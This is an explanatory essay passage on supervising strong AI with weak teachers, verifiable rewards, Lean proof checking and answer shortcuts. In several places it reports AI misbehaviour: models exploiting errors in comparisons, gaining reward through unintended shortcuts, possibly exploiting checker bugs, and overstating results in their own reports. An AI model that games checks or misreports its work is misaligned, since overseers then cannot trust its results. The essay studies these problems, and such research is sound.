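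They also tried an extreme case on the language tasks. Each question included the teacher's answer, so the student could copy it instead of predicting it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which had been the most effective remedy on these tasks, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

### When the student's examples differ from the teacher's

A teacher can also make systematic mistakes by relying on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer. Most photos of cows show pastures and most photos of camels show deserts, so a teacher may learn to identify the animal by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied whether a student can do better than such a teacher.

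In their mathematical model, ℓ is the share of unusual photos, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data. The share is *u* in the photos that the teacher labels for the student, and *t* in the final test. If teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels, the error caused by backgrounds is proportional to

(*t* − ℓ)² for the teacher and (*u* − ℓ)² for the student.

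The student has none of this error when *u* equals ℓ. But if ℓ is 0.4, *u* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.5, the error is proportional to 0.01 for the teacher and 0.09 for the student. The student filters out some other errors, so it does worse than its teacher overall only if the two groups of photos differ enough.

The researchers then tested pairs of image models on four sets of photos with misleading clues. When unusual photos made up at most 5% of the teacher's training data, students trained on similarly unbalanced photos beat their teachers on average. But the students' lead shrank when the researchers trained them on a more balanced set, probably because it contains more of the photos that the teacher labels badly.

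Their remedy was to retrain each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a smaller penalty for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four sets.

Teachers may also have to label material unlike anything they learned from, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on ordinary photos and had them label photos with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher.

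Similar problems occurred with wildlife photos from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. On the slides, the teacher was right 66.9% of the time and its student 67.8%, while a student trained on correct labels reached 97.9%. The average PGR over the three datasets was 0.02, compared with about 0.6 when teacher and student used the same kind of photos. The problem was less severe for product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, where PGR ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

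Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first learns from examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher while it continues training. This raised the average PGR on the three image datasets to 0.16 with three teachers and 0.19 with five to seven. In most cases, the student gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no access to the correct labels.

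But RAVEN sets the teachers' weights so that their combined labels match the student's own predictions, so a teacher with a simple, consistent bias might also gain weight. The teachers in the main experiments differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture how much human labellers differ, especially in fields that require expertise.

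### Choosing which labels and teachers to trust

Another approach, label refinement, has the strong model correct the labels before it learns from them. The model reads several questions with the weak teacher's answers, then writes its own answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* models this as a choice among "concepts", or ways of answering, that the strong model has already learned. The weak answers help it infer which concept to use, but it sometimes infers the wrong one.

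Suppose that 90% of medical questions call for a cautious doctor's answer and 10% for a friend's, and the model confuses the two 20% of the time in either direction. It will then answer like a doctor

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time. Refining more questions in the same way won't bring this figure closer to 90%. Someone who knew the confusion rate could work backwards, since (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9. Working backwards from distorted data is called deconvolution, and the paper proves that an idealised version of it recovers the target. That shows that better methods are possible, though the paper warns that this one may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

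The student could instead learn only from the labels most likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They trained the network on one general knowledge test with known answers, then used it to select which of the teacher's labels to keep on five other multiple-choice tests. One small teacher was right about half the time on these tests, but 98% of the labels the network kept were correct.

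In five of eight teacher-student pairings, students trained on the selected labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. They did better in one pairing and worse in two. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the selected labels and 81.2% with correct ones. The method became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

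Researchers can't read a person's internal activity in this way, so they would need other signs that a human teacher is reliable. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks the teacher the same question several times and gives less weight to uncertain answers. In *DC-W2S* (2026), Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues check whether several automated labellers agree about a step of biological reasoning and about similar steps. Both methods can detect confusion, but they can miss a firm misconception, because a person who holds one gives the same wrong answer every time and people who share it agree with one another. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully address annotators' biases and differences in expertise.

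Choosing the most accurate teacher can be a mistake. In the example of the courier who charges £10 per kilogram, a teacher who guessed £13 for one kilogram and £16 for two had an error of 12.5, but the student's error was only 2.5. Suppose a second teacher guesses £11.50 and £23. This teacher's error is lower, at (1.5² + 3²)/2 = 5.6, but the guesses are proportional to weight, so the student copies them exactly and also has an error of 5.6, which is higher than the 2.5 it had with the less accurate teacher.

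*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that this can happen with any number of teachers when the student is a linear model. It describes two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if the teachers' error had parts of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, and 4 + 2 = 6, worse than the teachers', if it filters out the smaller part.

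Even unlimited unlabelled examples can't always show which teacher to choose. If the courier actually charged £11.50 per kilogram, both teachers' guesses would look the same as before, but the second teacher would be perfect. A single receipt would show which teacher was right. Li and Cai show that, in general, the number of correct labels needed to choose among teachers depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student.

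In a simulation, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All the experiments were synthetic and do not show how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

### Experiments with human teachers

Few experiments have used people as the weak teachers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran one for *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, recruiting workers to write answers to instructions and compare answers under time limits. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on the written answers, then tried two ways of using the comparisons.

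One was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF that adjusts the model to favour the answers people prefer. In the other, iterative label refinement, the model wrote an alternative to each worker's answer. If a worker preferred the alternative, the researchers substituted it for the original in the training data, and then they retrained the model. Refinement improved on the workers' original answers and did better than DPO.

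Their experiments with small models as teachers suggest why. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, or the model being trained starts to exploit errors in the comparisons. But the same penalty stops that model from unlearning mistakes it learned from the written answers.

This is evidence that a strong model can improve on the work of hurried people. But people who lack time may make different mistakes from people who lack knowledge. Burns and colleagues proposed testing the second case by having third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) label data for the strongest models.

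Such a test would need questions that the labellers often get wrong but that experts or a program can answer correctly. Ideally, neither the questions nor similar ones would appear in the student's training text. Several people would have to label each question, and the researchers would have to record who gave which label. According to *REALM* (2026), most training pipelines take a majority vote and discard this record, which *REALM* uses to estimate each person's expertise.

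The researchers could then make a second set of labels with the same number of mistakes, spread over the questions at random. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, and the student reaches 90% when trained on the labels with random mistakes but only 72% when trained on the human labels. That would be strong evidence that the student copies human errors. A third set of labels, from a small model that is also right 70% of the time, would show whether people's mistakes are easier to copy than a model's.

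### Labelling only the easy cases

People may be able to label only the cases they find easy, where they make few mistakes, and rely on the student to apply what it learns to harder ones.

Several experiments support this. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on easy tasks can judge harder ones, even when the models that produce the answers don't generalise as well.

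Uzunoğlu and colleagues obtained a similar result with a teacher that could solve only 4% of a set of competition mathematics problems. They trained a stronger model on the teacher's most trustworthy solutions to other problems, and its score on the competition problems rose from 10.9% to 22.0%. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 22.9%.

Burns and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more, the training didn't help and sometimes made them slightly worse.

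Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the past answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. Their formula works like the Bradley–Terry model, treating each answer as a contest between a language model and a question. They split each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on one level, and tested them on the others. The models did best on neighbouring levels. The benefit faded as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

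The two sets of results may conflict partly because the studies measured difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, had little relation to difficulty for AI models. The highest correlation was 0.56, and many were near zero or negative. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, which would give a student a wider range of practice than the ten-level experiment allowed. But people had written correct answers to even the hardest questions in these datasets, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer.

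The proposal also assumes that people can tell which cases they will get right. Someone who has heard of Philadelphia but not Harrisburg may think naming the capital of Pennsylvania is easy.

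## What must people still get right when a machine checks the answers?

When a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, people don't have to label even the easy cases. Researchers call the program's score a verifiable reward. People state the problem and supply the checker, the AI proposes answers, and training makes the answers the checker accepts more likely. No step depends on what a person would have answered, so the AI can find answers that no person could have given.

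### Learning from the rules of Go

In the board game Go, the checker is the rule that decides who has won. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played itself 4.9 million times in three days, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move, a search looked ahead using the estimates of its neural network, and the network then learned to choose the search's move directly, much as in amplification. AlphaGo Zero later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

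Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. A program that learns only from the rules isn't trained to copy people's mistakes.

A checker also makes rare successes useful, because it can pick them out. If an AI solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. Extra attempts can do harm when the rater can be fooled, as in the earlier example of the persuasive fakes, but with a perfect checker their only downside is the time they take.

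### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It can check millions of steps, far more than a person could check without making a mistake.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

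In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns two quantities that people can compute from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*,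 explains that in Anthropic's proof, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table must have a size of at least

exp(*c*(ln *n*)⁴ᐟ³)

for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* ln *n*), and (ln *n*)⁴ᐟ³ eventually outgrows *k* ln *n* whatever *k* is, so no fixed power of *n* is enough.

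No teacher could have demonstrated these proofs, because nobody knew them. A checker can be useful without guiding the search. In an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found its arguments first and then translated them into Lean, which filtered out the unsound ones. Fewer than half of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none.

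### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can tell whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is 3 or more. The post's two-line version says the same of all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a grammatical statement, but no proof of it could pass the kernel, so the slip would only waste the AI's time.

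The same slip does more harm in a problem that asks for an example. Suppose someone who doubted Fermat's theorem asked an AI to find natural numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. The AI could answer 0, 0 and 0, and the kernel would accept the proof, but the answer would be useless because the theorem is only about positive numbers.

Searching for proofs tends to expose such mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal problems contain a slip that makes them trivially easy, and that the AI can solve 9% of the others, roughly the share in the October release. It will solve about 88 problems as intended and all 20 of the faulty ones. Although 2% of the statements are faulty, nearly a fifth of the proofs will fail to prove what was intended. If these proofs also earned rewards in training, the AI would learn to look for slips. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of open problems written in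 Lean, asks its users to report and fix incorrect statements.

A correct statement can also be weaker than a reader expects. The Xena post counts 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader could wrongly take "comes with Lean code" to mean that the kernel had checked the paper's main result.

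Something similar happened later that month, when both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any method must solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI had checked by machine was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed version. People can leave this comparison to AI too, but then they have to trust its reading of what they meant.

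For some theorems, it is easy to compare the formal statement with the intended one. One October result shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the function that human experts have checked, from Lean's standard library, Mathlib. The comparison is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom's AI proved the classification in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

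According to Xena, the strongest evidence that this long statement is right is that it has a proof. If a definition had left one of the groups off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could pass. But a proof rules out only mistakes that would make the statement false. If a definition were so loose that every group counted as being on the list, the theorem would be easy to prove but uninformative.

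### Can a proof fool the checker?

The checker can have faults of its own. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Several checkers, like several voters, help only if they don't share the same mistake. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but not in the software that runs it. Breitner therefore made another version in a different programming language, Rust, because the software that runs it is unlikely to have the same bugs.

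Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, so that danger was mostly hypothetical. Mathematicians used con-leche, an AI-written checker, to check the AI-written Riemann proof, and this has already helped people to trust the proof. People still had to get the definition of a valid proof right, but that definition is much shorter than the proof.

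### Right answers by unintended methods

Most checkers examine much less than Lean does. For a science question, a program usually compares the final answer with the correct one and ignores the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models reach right answers by guessing, searching through candidates or asserting a formula they should have derived.

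In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves the answer right. That is enough for someone who wants the primes, but someone who wants to know whether the model understands number theory would need a different checker.

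Three AI judges voted on whether each solution used a shortcut. They flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the competition and exam questions, the share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models.

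A simple calculation suggests why shortcuts matter more on hard problems. If an attempt is a proper solution with probability *p* and a wrong method that passes with probability *q*, the share of accepted answers that are proper solutions is

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000. If the AI properly solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, 91% of accepted answers are proper solutions. If it does so once in 100,000 attempts, only 9% are. The same flaw in the checker that hardly mattered on the easier problem accounts for most of the accepted answers on the harder one. Difficulty isn't the only influence on how many accepted answers are improper, though. The judges flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics test, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because whole numbers are easier to guess than formulas.

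The exact rates are uncertain. The judges agreed with human experts on about 75% of a sample of 300 solutions. They missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. But with those error rates, the judges would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions took them, so the lowest reported rates could be too high.

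Ren and colleagues also told three of the stronger models not to use shortcuts and let them give up on a problem. Under the strictest instructions, the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers marked right fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share that was both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of proper solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly. The experiment did not train the models, but training that rewards only final answers would reinforce shortcuts along with proper solutions.

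### Work that a program can't check

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can verify any proposed solution. Much of Epoch AI's own research work can't be checked this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which it published in November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from that work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

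The contrast with mathematics is partly due to how the results were counted. The October release is famous for the 372 problems on which the model made progress, although it made none on about 3,600 others. Epoch AI, by contrast, counted every task. A model that succeeds one time in eleven is very useful if a program can find the successes, but much less useful if someone has to read everything it writes.

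Epoch AI's staff could reliably grade the work in its test, but grading was slow. If each grade took an hour, 100,000 grades would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Developers could have AI models grade instead, but models that rate their own output above better human work would reward the weaker answers. That bias might also explain why the models relied on their first attempts, because a model that overrates its draft will seldom improve it.

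Missing judgement explains less of the result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Success could be measured by how much improvement the method brought. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so having the right idea wasn't enough. The models also showed poor judgement by overstating their results in their reports, but judging those reports better would not have improved the methods. The cost of experiments may have mattered more. A proof checker can test many attempts cheaply, while each new training method has to be tried out on a model.

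Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training came closer to isolating the effect of the judge. At its peak, the model trained with an AI judge was only a few points less accurate than the one trained with a program, but its accuracy then declined. Competition problems are much shorter than research tasks, so the gap could be larger for research. Researchers could test this by training an AI on long tasks that a program can check, but giving it only as many verdicts as a human grader could realistically provide. If it then did as badly as the models in Epoch AI's tests, a shortage of judgement would be enough to explain those models' results.
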